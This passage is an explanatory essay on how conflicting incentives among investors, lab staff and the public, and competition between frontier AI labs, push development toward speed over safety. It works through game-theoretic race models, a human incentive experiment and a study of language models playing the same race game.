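# How conflicting incentives among investors, labs and researchers, and competition between labs, make AI development less safe

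## Who decides how AI is built, and what is a coordination failure?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. People in the field call them frontier labs, or just labs. Investors fund a lab's work, executives and a board direct it, researchers carry it out, and the results affect the public. These groups want different things and bear different shares of the risk, and the labs compete with one another. As a result, a lab can move faster and test less than most of the people involved would choose if they could all decide together.

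In July 2026 many of those people said so openly. Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had asked the US government for tools to slow AI development if needed. They wrote in their letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories came to include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. Amodei has the formal authority to slow Anthropic down himself, but he turned to the government mainly because of what Anthropic's rivals would do if it slowed down alone.

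In AI safety, "misalignment" usually means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), uses the word that way. It lists race dynamics, corporate indifference and coordination failures separately as "risk amplifiers", conditions that make every kind of AI risk more likely and more severe. Stakeholder misalignment is a conflict of incentives among the people who fund, run and staff a lab, or between them and the public. Either kind of misalignment can occur without the other, so a lab with conflicting incentives could still train an obedient model. But conflicts between people can make AI failures more likely, because racing leaves less time for safety research and testing (Grey and Segerie, 2025).

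### The parties and their stakes

AI labs have several kinds of investors. Venture funds buy stakes in young companies and hope to sell them at a large profit. Big technology companies also invest, partly because a growing lab is a customer for their data centers. Once a lab lists its shares on an exchange, anyone with a brokerage account can buy them.

Investors' influence varies from lab to lab. Anthropic, which had to disclose its ownership before selling shares to the public, describes an unusual division of votes in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The seven co-founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. Employees receive a class of stock that votes only on a few limited questions. Amazon and Google hold stock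 with almost no votes, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Public shareholders split the remaining 49.9%, which the company says will generally not be enough to change the outcome of a vote.

At Anthropic, the founders mostly decide how AI is built. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, that they will run the company more or less indefinitely, and that founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

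Investors who cannot outvote a company's founders still have power, because they can decline to buy the next batch of shares. Mowshowitz also counts roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power, against $131 billion on hand, and a company in that position has to keep earning or raising money. Researchers have similar power because they can refuse a task, object in public or go to a competitor. Anthropic included the possible loss of key staff among the business risks it disclosed to investors.

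The public influences AI development only indirectly, through elections, regulators and courts, which all move more slowly than labs' release schedules. Most Americans seem to want AI to slow down. In a February 2026 Pew poll cited in the essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, 63% said AI is advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. But the public is also an investor. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that roughly 40% of the US stock market is linked to AI and that a third of American wealth is in shares. A slowdown could therefore cost money to many of the people who say they want one.

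| Party | Gains from speed | Losses in a catastrophe | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture funds and technology companies | A more valuable stake; for some, more computing sales | The investment, plus their own part of the general harm | Can fund the lab or refuse to |
| Public shareholders | A higher share price | The value of the shares, plus their own part of the general harm | Can sell; often few effective votes |
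| Executives and board | A lead over rivals, wealth, influence over the technology | The company, their reputation, their own safety | Set the pace of training and release |
| Researchers | Valuable equity, work on the most advanced systems | Their equity, their career, their own safety | Can refuse, speak out or leave |
| The public | Earlier medicines and cheaper services; returns on savings | Lives and livelihoods, for most people with little profit to set against them | Elections, regulation, lawsuits |

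Everyone in the table would lose something in a catastrophe, and a bad enough one would kill investors along with everybody else. But they differ in how much they stand to gain relative to what they could lose. Someone who owns 1% of a lab collects 1% of its profit but bears only one person's share of a harm to eight billion people.

### Externalities, agents and coordination failures

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on someone other than the person who made it. If criminals use a lab's model to break into the computers of a hospital that never bought anything from the lab, the damage to the hospital is an externality. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains that companies tend to spend too little on preventing such harms because the benefits of prevention go to others.

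Suppose, for illustration, that releasing a model early would earn a lab $2 billion but carry a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, five times what the lab would earn, so the release is a bad deal for the world as a whole. But if the lab is worth $1 trillion, its owners can't lose more than that, and their expected loss is only $1 billion. They would still come out $1 billion ahead on average, so they could favor the release even if they meant no harm and judged the odds correctly.

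In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic says it designed its governance for moments when it expects the consequences of its decisions "to reach far beyond Anthropic". It has also warned prospective shareholders that a serious safety incident involving any frontier AI could hurt its business, even if its own models caused none of the damage (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The extreme case is a shared hazard, a catastrophe that would harm every lab and the public, whichever lab caused it. A shared hazard gives each lab some selfish reason to be careful, but a weaker one than the public has, because each lab counts only its own part of the loss.

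A principal–agent problem is the difficulty of getting someone who acts on your behalf (the agent) to pursue your aims and not their own. For instance, a pension fund might buy Anthropic stock for the return, and the founders might then hold back a lucrative model because they worry about its safety. The agent can also be the one who puts growth first, as when trustees elect directors to protect a public purpose and the directors, who see the revenue figures every month, come to favor growth. Weak shareholder control is therefore neither good nor bad for safety in itself, because it frees the founders from shareholders who would hurry them as well as from those who might want them to stop.

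A coordination failure is an outcome that all parties like less than another they could reach by acting together. For example, several labs might each drop a month of safety testing to release first. If they all do this, they release in the same order as before, but with less-tested models. A coordination failure requires at least two labs, unlike an externality, which one lab can produce alone.

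Some coordination failures benefit outsiders. Askell and colleagues give the example of a price war, which hurts companies but helps customers, and antitrust law exists partly to stop companies from agreeing to avoid that kind of competition. A race that erodes safety is different because it harms both the companies and the public. Anyone who wants labs to coordinate has to show that they would be preventing this shared harm, and not protecting themselves from competition that benefits the public.

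### Two games

Game theory helps explain why sensible labs might reach an outcome that none of them likes. In a simple example, two labs, A and B, each choose to be careful or fast without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is Lab A's payoff and the second is Lab B's, with higher numbers being better.

The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from two suspects under separate questioning, each of whom does better by betraying the other. For the labs it looks like this:

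| | Lab B careful | Lab B fast |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Lab A fast | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Lab B is careful, Lab A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by going fast. A therefore does better by going fast whatever B does. The same reasoning applies to B, so both go fast and get 1 each, when they could have got 3 each by being careful.

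A promise from B to be careful does not change A's best choice, and neither does A's trust in B. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B being careful. Being careful is then worth 3*p* to A on average, while going fast is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1. Going fast is better by exactly one point whatever the value of *p*, so even if A fully believes B's promise, A does better by exploiting it and going fast.

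Something has to change the payoffs, and that is what enforcement does. Suppose a regulator takes two points from any lab that goes fast. A lone fast lab now ends up with 2, and two fast labs get −1 each. Being careful is now the better choice whether the rival is careful (3 rather than 2) or fast (0 rather than −1). With these numbers, any penalty above one point is enough, provided that someone can detect the offense and collect the penalty.

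The stag hunt differs in one crucial comparison. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, while either can catch a rabbit alone, so each wants to join the stag hunt only if the other will. For the labs:

| | Lab B careful | Lab B fast |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A careful | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Lab A fast | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here, if its rival is careful, a lab gets 4 by being careful too and 3 by going fast. The 3 can represent winning the market but facing a risk of disaster that cancels out the gain. If its rival goes fast, a lab gets 2 by going fast too and 0 by being careful. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither lab can gain by changing course alone. In one, both labs are careful, and in the other, both go fast. Both labs prefer the careful equilibrium, but they can still get stuck in the fast one.

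The labs stay stuck because each doubts that the other will be careful. If *p* is the probability that Lab A's rival will be careful, Lab A's expected payoff is 4*p* from being careful and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, from going fast. Being careful is better only when *p* is above two thirds. With the same preferences, a lab that is 60% sure its rival will be careful goes fast (2.6 against 2.4), while a lab that is 80% sure holds back (3.2 against 2.8).

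This is why a stag hunt needs only assurance. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that once each side is confident the other will comply, neither has a reason to cheat, and the hard part of an agreement becomes verification. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the lab Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing the July letter, saying that it helps create common knowledge that labs may need to coordinate. Coordination also becomes easier if a careful lab loses less when its rival is fast. If its payoff in that case were 1 instead of 0, the level of trust required would drop from two thirds to one half.

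People disagree about which table fits the labs. Axios called their situation a classic prisoner's dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND study of two rival countries, found that their race could be either game, depending on whether the expected gain from speeding up alone outweighs the shared harm from a risky system. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that even two firms that care only about profit may race or hold back, depending on the danger. The numbers in the tables are illustrative. The order of the payoffs makes a game a prisoner's dilemma, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) cautions against reading much into the numbers beyond that order. The two-thirds threshold, however, does depend on the size of the payoffs.

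Both tables also describe a single choice, whereas labs interact repeatedly. Askell and colleagues think one-shot games therefore make the outlook too gloomy, since a lab that cheats today can expect retaliation later. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, suppose each lab threatens to go fast forever after the other's first breach. Cheating gains one point now and loses two in every later round, so a lab does better by keeping the deal if it values each round at more than a third of the one before it. The labs then enforce the deal themselves. But the threat works only if there is a next round, and Abraham and colleagues treat the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can replace human thinking in most economically important work) as a one-time event that ends the game. The closer the labs believe they are to it, the less the threat of later retaliation deters them.

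### Inside the lab and between labs

The games treat each lab as a single player with one set of payoffs, but people within a real lab would value the same outcomes differently.

Suppose a lab's researchers arrive at the stag-hunt payoffs by counting the harm a disaster would do to everyone, and that 1.5 points of that expected harm fall on outsiders whenever at least one lab goes fast. An investor who ignores the harm to outsiders would assign 4.5 to a lone fast lab, 3.5 to each lab if both go fast, and 1.5 to a careful lab beside a fast one. Two careful labs would still get 4 each. For the investor, going fast is better whatever the other lab does, even though both labs going fast is worse than both being careful. The investor therefore faces a prisoner's dilemma, while the researchers face a stag hunt. Whoever has the final say inside the lab determines which game it plays against its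 rivals, and therefore whether assurance that they will be careful would be enough to slow it down.

Competition between labs also affects how people inside a lab reason about safety. Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and left in 2026, writes in the open letter *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) that people who believe Anthropic will do more good than its competitors have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and that compromises on safety then become easier to justify. This is one former employee's view, but the mechanism can operate without greedy investors, as long as staff trust a rival less than themselves. It would also explain how a chief executive can sign a letter about slowing down and still continue development. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators on its own but will do the rest of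 what it calls pacing only if the whole industry does.

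## Why would a lab that fears catastrophe cut safety to keep up?

A lab can regard an AI catastrophe as the worst possible outcome and still accept a higher chance of causing one when safety work takes time and a rival is close. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) explains why, and researchers who model AI races still build on it.

### Two teams and a small lead

In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe.

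In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − *e*, and a catastrophe at 0. They call *e* "enmity", meaning how much a team minds another team winning. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a catastrophe.

Enmity, *e*, covers everything a team loses by finishing second instead of first, and it doesn't require hatred. It could be high for a purely commercial lab because the winner takes most of the market, or for a lab full of idealists if its staff trust nobody else with the technology.

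Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and one leads by *d*. If the leader picks safety level *s*, the trailing team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. Winning that way is worth about *s* − *d* to it. If it accepts second place, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the trailing team. It is indifferent between the two when

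*s* − *d* = (1 − *e*)*s*, which gives *s* = *d*/*e*.

The leader chooses a safety level of *d*/*e*, or total safety if *d*/*e* is more than 1. If it were any safer than *d*/*e*, the trailing team would overtake it, and being less safe would add risk without helping it win. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula for any number of teams, with *d* as the gap between the top two.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, if the leader starts at total safety, the trailing team can win by setting its own safety just under 0.8. Winning that way is worth nearly 0.8 to it, while second place is worth 0.5. The leader therefore cuts its own safety slightly to stay in front, the trailing team cuts again, and so on. Each cut is a sensible reply to the last. The cutting stops when the leader is at 0.4 and the trailing team is at 0.2, because winning would then be worth 0.2 to the trailing team,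 the same as losing to a leader that succeeds 40% of the time. The risk of disaster is now 60%. With an enmity of 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%.

The cuts don't change which team wins. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader would have got a payoff of 1 and the trailing team 0.5 if both had kept to total safety. Instead they get 0.4 and 0.2. Both are worse off, so this is a coordination failure in the strict sense. With an enmity of 1, the trailing team gets nothing either way, so it has nothing to gain from an agreement not to cut safety.

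The formula also supports safety-minded labs' frequent argument that a careful lab should try to stay well ahead. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.5 is enough for the leader to be totally safe. But that safety lasts only as long as the lead, so a rival that spends heavily to close the gap makes the leader's system more dangerous, even if the rival never wins.

The percentages come from assuming that each unit of safety reduces capability by exactly one unit and that a team without precautions is certain to cause a disaster, so they are not forecasts. In reality, some safety work also makes a product more reliable, so a lab would want to do it anyway. Abraham and colleagues, the RAND researchers, add that the model leaves out the incentives behind teams' investment decisions. Only the direction of the results carries over to real labs, where a smaller lead or a bigger prize means less safety.

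### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also asked what happens when there are more teams, and when the teams know more about each other. They compared three conditions: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows every team's capability, as in the example above.

The answers depend on µ, the range of the teams' capabilities. When µ is small, the teams are nearly equal, so cutting safety can easily decide the race. Differences in skill usually decide it when µ is large, so a team gains little by cutting safety. The table gives the chance of disaster for an enmity of 0.5, calculated from the paper's formulas.

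| Range of capability (µ) | Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 6 | 2 | 0% | 2% | 8% |
| 6 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 19% |

More teams usually mean more danger. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader's safety depends on its gap to the runner-up, and that gap shrinks as more teams join. With *n* teams, the average gap is µ/(*n* + 1), where µ is the range of capabilities, so it is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five.

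The exception is in the column where each team knows only its own capability. With µ at 6, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 2% to 0.5%. Only weak teams cut safety in this case, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too, which becomes less likely as teams join. This matters little for policy because the risk there is already low.

In the model, teams that know nothing about anyone's strength, including their own, are never less safe than teams that know more. They are usually much safer, because a team that can't tell whether it is ahead or behind has less reason to gamble. But more knowledge doesn't always increase the danger. With µ at 1, two teams that know each other's strength as well as their own face a 42% risk of catastrophe, compared with 56% for two that know only their own. With µ at 6, the teams that know both face the higher risk.

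"Racing to the Precipice" described total ignorance as close to the real situation in 2013, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. That description fits today's labs much less well, because they publish benchmark scores with every release.

Newer models support the concern that more competitors make AI development less safe, but not the claim that labs are safer when they know less about each other's capabilities. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes two of them. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn show that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed, and Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

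The disagreement about secrecy probably comes from different assumptions about what the teams can do. In the 2013 model, teams choose once and use information only to judge how close the race is. But labs that want to hold each other to a slower pace over several years need to see whether a rival is cheating. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams might keep their knowledge secret in some situations, but added in a footnote that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

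### When the racers themselves would want speed

Putting safety ahead of speed is not always the better choice. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many rounds to find out when cutting corners is a problem and when it only makes development faster.

Two teams need *W* rounds of work to reach a final prize *B*. In each round, a team plays either Safe, which has a cost and moves it at speed 1, or Unsafe, which has no cost and moves it at a higher speed *s*. The teams also share some income each round, and the faster team gets more. A team that plays Unsafe may suffer a setback that wipes out its earnings. The chance is *p* if it plays Unsafe in every round and proportionally less if it does so in only some rounds.

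Han and colleagues modeled a population of 100 teams that tend to copy whichever strategy earns more, rather than teams that reason perfectly. Some always play Safe, some always play Unsafe, and some start Safe and then repeat their rival's last move.

Consider a short race, in which the final prize dwarfs everything a team earns along the way. If both teams are Safe, each can expect half the prize after *W* rounds. If both are Unsafe, each can expect half the prize in a shorter time, *W*/*s* rounds, but keeps it only with probability 1 − *p*. Per round, then, the racers do better by both being Safe when

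*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

For teams that move 1.5 times as fast by cutting corners, the threshold is 33%.

What the teams actually do follows a different threshold. An Unsafe team beats a Safe one to the whole prize, so Safe play spreads through the population only if setbacks are likely enough to cancel that advantage too. Han and colleagues show that this requires

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*),

or 78% at the same speed. Between 33% and 78% the teams drift into cutting corners although all of them would earn more by being careful, and regulation would help them. Above 78% they are careful without being told. Below 33% they cut corners and are better off for it, so a rule that forced them to be careful would cost them money.

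Adding teams widens the range of risk levels at which teams prefer mutual safety but don't choose it. With five teams, they still prefer mutual safety when the risk is above 33%, but they don't choose it until the risk passes 94%, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one team that cuts corners and wins.

In long races, the final prize is far off, so income along the way matters more, and teams may instead be more cautious than is good for them. With the paper's example payoffs and no monitoring, two Unsafe teams earn more than two Safe ones as long as the risk is below 50%. Yet teams that start Safe and copy their rival have the advantage over always-Unsafe teams once the risk passes 25%. When the risk is between 25% and 50%, Han and colleagues would have policymakers encourage risk-taking.

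These conclusions depend on defining "social welfare" as the average payoff of the racers. In an extension of the model, one team's setback also hurts its competitors, but people outside the race are never counted. Leaving them out is reasonable if the setback is a failed product, but not if it is a catastrophe, since hardly anyone outside a lab would accept a 30% chance of one to get the technology sooner. Counting harm to outsiders would lower the 33% threshold, so the argument that speed is good for everyone would hold in fewer cases.

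In the model, the chance of getting caught strongly discourages Unsafe play in long races. It has almost no effect in short ones, even if a team that gets caught also loses its income in later rounds, because that income is trivial next to the prize. So if a regulator fines a lab some share of its current revenue, the fine is unlikely to have much effect when the lab thinks it is a year away from something worth a hundred times as much.

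### Which game is the race to general AI?

The teams in Han's model mostly risk their own earnings. In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, two countries race to artificial general intelligence, and a risky system harms both, whichever one builds it. The first to arrive gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If they go at the same speed, each has an even chance of arriving first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance drops to *x*, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both suffer an expected harm *c*.

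When both are careful, each can expect the average of *A* and *B*. By accelerating alone, a country gains

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*.

If this is positive, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is negative, the race is a coordination game whose payoffs rank in the same order as those in the stag hunt.

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.3. If both countries are careful, each expects 70. A country that accelerates alone expects 12 more, minus the shared harm *c*. If *c* is 8, each country accelerates whatever the other does, and both end up with 62. If *c* is 20, neither wants to accelerate first, and both can stay at 70 as long as each expects the other to stay careful. If they lose that confidence, both accelerate and end up with 50.

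The RAND researchers, writing about the United States and China, expect incentives to keep favoring speed until there are ways to coordinate based on a shared understanding of the danger. Verification matters in both games because a country that expects its rival to accelerate will want to accelerate too.

That last result assumes that the harm *c* is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, an assumption the paper describes as open to change. Under it, once a rival has accelerated, joining in adds no further harm. If a second racer added more than 12 points of expected harm in the example, a country would do better to hold back even when its rival accelerates. How much danger the second racer adds is an empirical question, and a lot of the case for "if we don't, they will" depends on the answer.

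The RAND model's players are countries, and applying it to labs changes the numbers. A lab counts less of the shared harm than a government would, so *c* is smaller and a prisoner's dilemma is more likely. But a lab's prize may also be smaller. The model also assumes that both players see the same risks and rewards, while the people who run labs disagree about them.

Abraham and colleagues also let the race run for many rounds, with a probability *q* that general AI does not arrive in any given round. Meanwhile the countries earn something from the weaker AI they already have. If each country commits to one speed until general AI arrives, both stay careful when

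((1 − *q*)/*q*) × (gain from accelerating alone) < *C* − *F*,

where *C* is what a careful country earns each round beside a careful rival, and *F* is what it would earn by accelerating alone. In the example with *c* at 8, the gain from accelerating is 4. If *q* is 0.9, being careful has to earn 0.44 more per round than going fast. If *q* is 0.5, it has to earn 4 more.

This condition is hard for AI companies to meet, since releasing sooner normally earns more money. When it isn't met, two companies can still keep each other careful by each threatening to rush from then on if the other does. This can work while general AI looks distant, provided the two would earn more in the meantime by both being careful than by both rushing.

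### What people did with real money

All these results come from equations about imaginary players. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han had people play a version of the repeated race, with money at stake.

Participants recruited online played in pairs, each as a company in a race for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit that round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After each round, they saw each other's choices, earnings, progress and accumulated risk.

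The race lasted at least five rounds. From then on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize. Only winners could suffer a setback, which would cost them everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe. With a maximum risk of 60%, someone who won after playing Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

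The researchers varied only the maximum risk, setting it at 10%, 60% or 90%. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onward.

| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices | Expected units each if both always play Safe | Expected units each if both always play Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 59 | 27 |
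| 90% | 136 | 56% | 59 | 7 |

The researchers publicly registered their hypotheses before collecting data, so that they could not choose a theory after seeing the results. They expected players to be safer at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but players chose Unsafe equally often at both levels. They also expected a player's attitude to risk, which they measured beforehand with a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but it did not.

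The researchers added the 10% condition later, after noticing that people were not behaving as their original model predicted. People chose Unsafe more often in that condition, but at a 10% risk two players who always cut corners earn slightly more than two who never do, so cutting corners was not a mistake. The 90% condition is more worrying because people still chose Unsafe more than half the time, even though a pair who always did so would lose nearly all their expected earnings.

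After their results supported neither hypothesis, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. Exploratory analysis like this is useful, but any pattern it finds needs a new experiment to confirm it, because anyone who searches enough data will find some patterns by chance.

The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In the fullest version of the analysis, the coefficient was 0.607, which multiplies the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 1.8. A player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would choose it about 65% of the time. The estimate is for players who had just played Safe themselves, so it describes how people who were being careful responded when a rival cut corners. The race models predict this behavior.

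The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives Unsafe play, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This effect was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left the player's first-round choice out of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the pattern disappeared or reversed slightly. That may be because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so the leaders include many people who prefer to play that way.

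Even the matching result is weaker in the type of statistical model the researchers preregistered, where the opponent's coefficient drops to 0.28 and narrowly misses significance. They also warn that their figures are associations and do not isolate the effect of one move on the next. A player might copy an Unsafe opponent out of self-defense, out of spite, or after noticing that Unsafe earns more, and each reason would call for a different remedy.

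The experiment also had no group that played without a rival, so we can't tell how much Unsafe play came from competition and how much from the higher pay in every round.

### From a £2 prize to a frontier lab

The 100-unit prize was worth £2. Participants also received £2 for taking part and could earn a bonus of at most £5 across the whole session. Someone who accepts a 90% chance of losing £2 might be much more careful when a company or the world is at risk.

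The experiment is useful evidence even though its stakes were small. It shows that ordinary people with no ideology, no investors and no particular liking for risk can end up cutting corners in a race, and that many of them respond to what a rival does. Its results can also count against a theory, as they did with the researchers' predictions about risk. If people had ignored their opponents entirely, that would have been some evidence against the idea that racing spreads from one competitor to another.

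Such a game can't measure how strongly a real lab would respond. The players could not talk, sign an agreement, call for regulation or hire an auditor. They knew their exact level of risk at all times, while labs argue about theirs. The players also decided alone and within two minutes, whereas a lab has a reputation to lose, and its decisions take months and involve people who want different things.

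The experiment's biggest gap is its treatment of catastrophe. A setback hit only the winner, so at a maximum risk of 90% a player could even do better by deliberately staying just behind an Unsafe rival. Staying behind would give no protection from a hazard that everyone shares. The experiment did not test whether people would be more careful with a danger to everyone than with a danger to themselves, or less careful because others bear most of it.

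### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the two-player race against copies of themselves, and compared their play with that of the human participants over the first five rounds. The group included both of the experimenters.

| Player | Unsafe choices in rounds 1–5 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
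| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models.

GPT-5.4-nano's choices here look almost human, but only on average. When Pham and colleagues tested which facts about the game best predicted the next move, the opponent's last choice carried 48% of the weight for humans and 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. The best predictor for GPT-5-nano was its position in the race. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe on nearly every decision when the maximum risk was low and on almost none when it was high. People's choices barely differed between maximum risks of 60% and 90%, and individual people varied far more than copies of any one model did.

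Theory was no better at predicting what the humans did. Fernández Domingos and Han used a model of how strategies spread, much like the one in Han's earlier work. At its main setting, the model predicts 99% Unsafe play at the lowest maximum risk, 98% at the middle one and 2% at the highest. The human figures were 64%, 56% and 56%. The model's predictions get closer to these only when it includes a lot of random behavior.

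Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players, using two of the models. Adding competitors had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. These runs can't show whether more competitors make a race more dangerous, because changing the number of players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions.

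It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. When the researchers quizzed a separate small model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of a race only 37% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. The researchers did not report the same test for the seven models in the table, so a low Unsafe rate might reflect caution or confusion.

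The models were very sensitive to suggestion. In one set of runs, the researchers added a description of the company's executive to the instructions, at six levels from very cautious to very fond of risk. Switching from the most cautious description to the most risk-loving raised GPT-5.4-nano's rate of Unsafe play by 98 percentage points, while changing the actual maximum risk had moved it by no more than 8 points. In the human experiment, a person's own taste for risk made almost no difference.

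## How much faster do rival labs go than they would under a common rule?

The race models and experiments suggest that rivalry makes competitors less careful, but they don't show how many months faster labs go. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates this in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In Gan's main scenario, three rival labs get through the most dangerous stretch of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that suits the labs best, the same stretch takes 69 months, with about a 6% chance of catastrophe.

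The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions. Gan took them and the number of labs from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project's August 2026 set of proposals for regulation. Nobody has measured these quantities, and Gan calls the whole calibration illustrative. The 69 months and the 6% are the model's results under these assumptions.

### Three uses for the same chips

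Gan's "takeoff period" starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Safety research always gets 5%, so a lab chooses only the share *x* that goes to capability research, and it keeps that share for the whole period. Racing labs choose 50%.

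Cutting research delays a lab less than one might expect. In the model, quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research at a given level of capability, and each lab's total compute doubles every six months, so a slower lab reaches the later stages with many more chips. With Gan's numbers filled in, the length of the takeoff period in months is

*T*(*x*) = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/*x*)).

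Cutting research's share of a lab's compute from 50% to 25% lengthens the timeline from 18 months to only 22. To lengthen it to 69 months, the lab has to cut that share to 0.06%. This nearly halts research at first, but compute grows almost 3,000-fold in 69 months, so by the end 0.06% of it is more than all the compute the lab had at the start.

In this model, danger comes from training stronger AI systems, whose properties are still unknown, and from having systems of a given capability in use. Safety research reduces both, and a year of it cuts the danger at every later level of capability by almost two thirds. Going slower allows more research before each step, but it also keeps dangerous systems in use for longer. With Gan's numbers, the extra research reduces danger by more than the longer use adds. The case for a slower pace depends mostly on how productive safety research is, because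 if it achieved nothing, delay would only add danger, and neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down.

A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake. If there is no catastrophe, each lab ends up with a business worth *B*, and one also wins a prize Π, which stands for commercial leadership. Gan sets Π at three times *B*. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee the prize, because customers can switch to a later model. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by *e*^κ, where κ is 0.075. A lab that arrives a year before two rivals that are level with each other has a 55% chance of the prize, compared with 33% if all three arrive together.

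### The price of one more month

Gan measures the benefit of slowing down in terms of cumulative hazard, *H*, which is the danger added up over the whole takeoff period. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*), so a 75% chance corresponds to a hazard of 1.39. The value of a month, *V*, is how much *H* would fall if every lab took one more month over the takeoff period. At racing speed, *V* is 8.3%, or 0.083, so the extra month would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.

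The cost of that month depends on who is deciding. Under a common rule, all the labs arrive together, so one of them gets the prize whatever the speed, and the only cost of delay is getting the money later. Gan sets this cost, the monthly discount rate *r*, at 0.25%. Under a common rule, another month is therefore worth taking as long as *V* is at least 0.25%.

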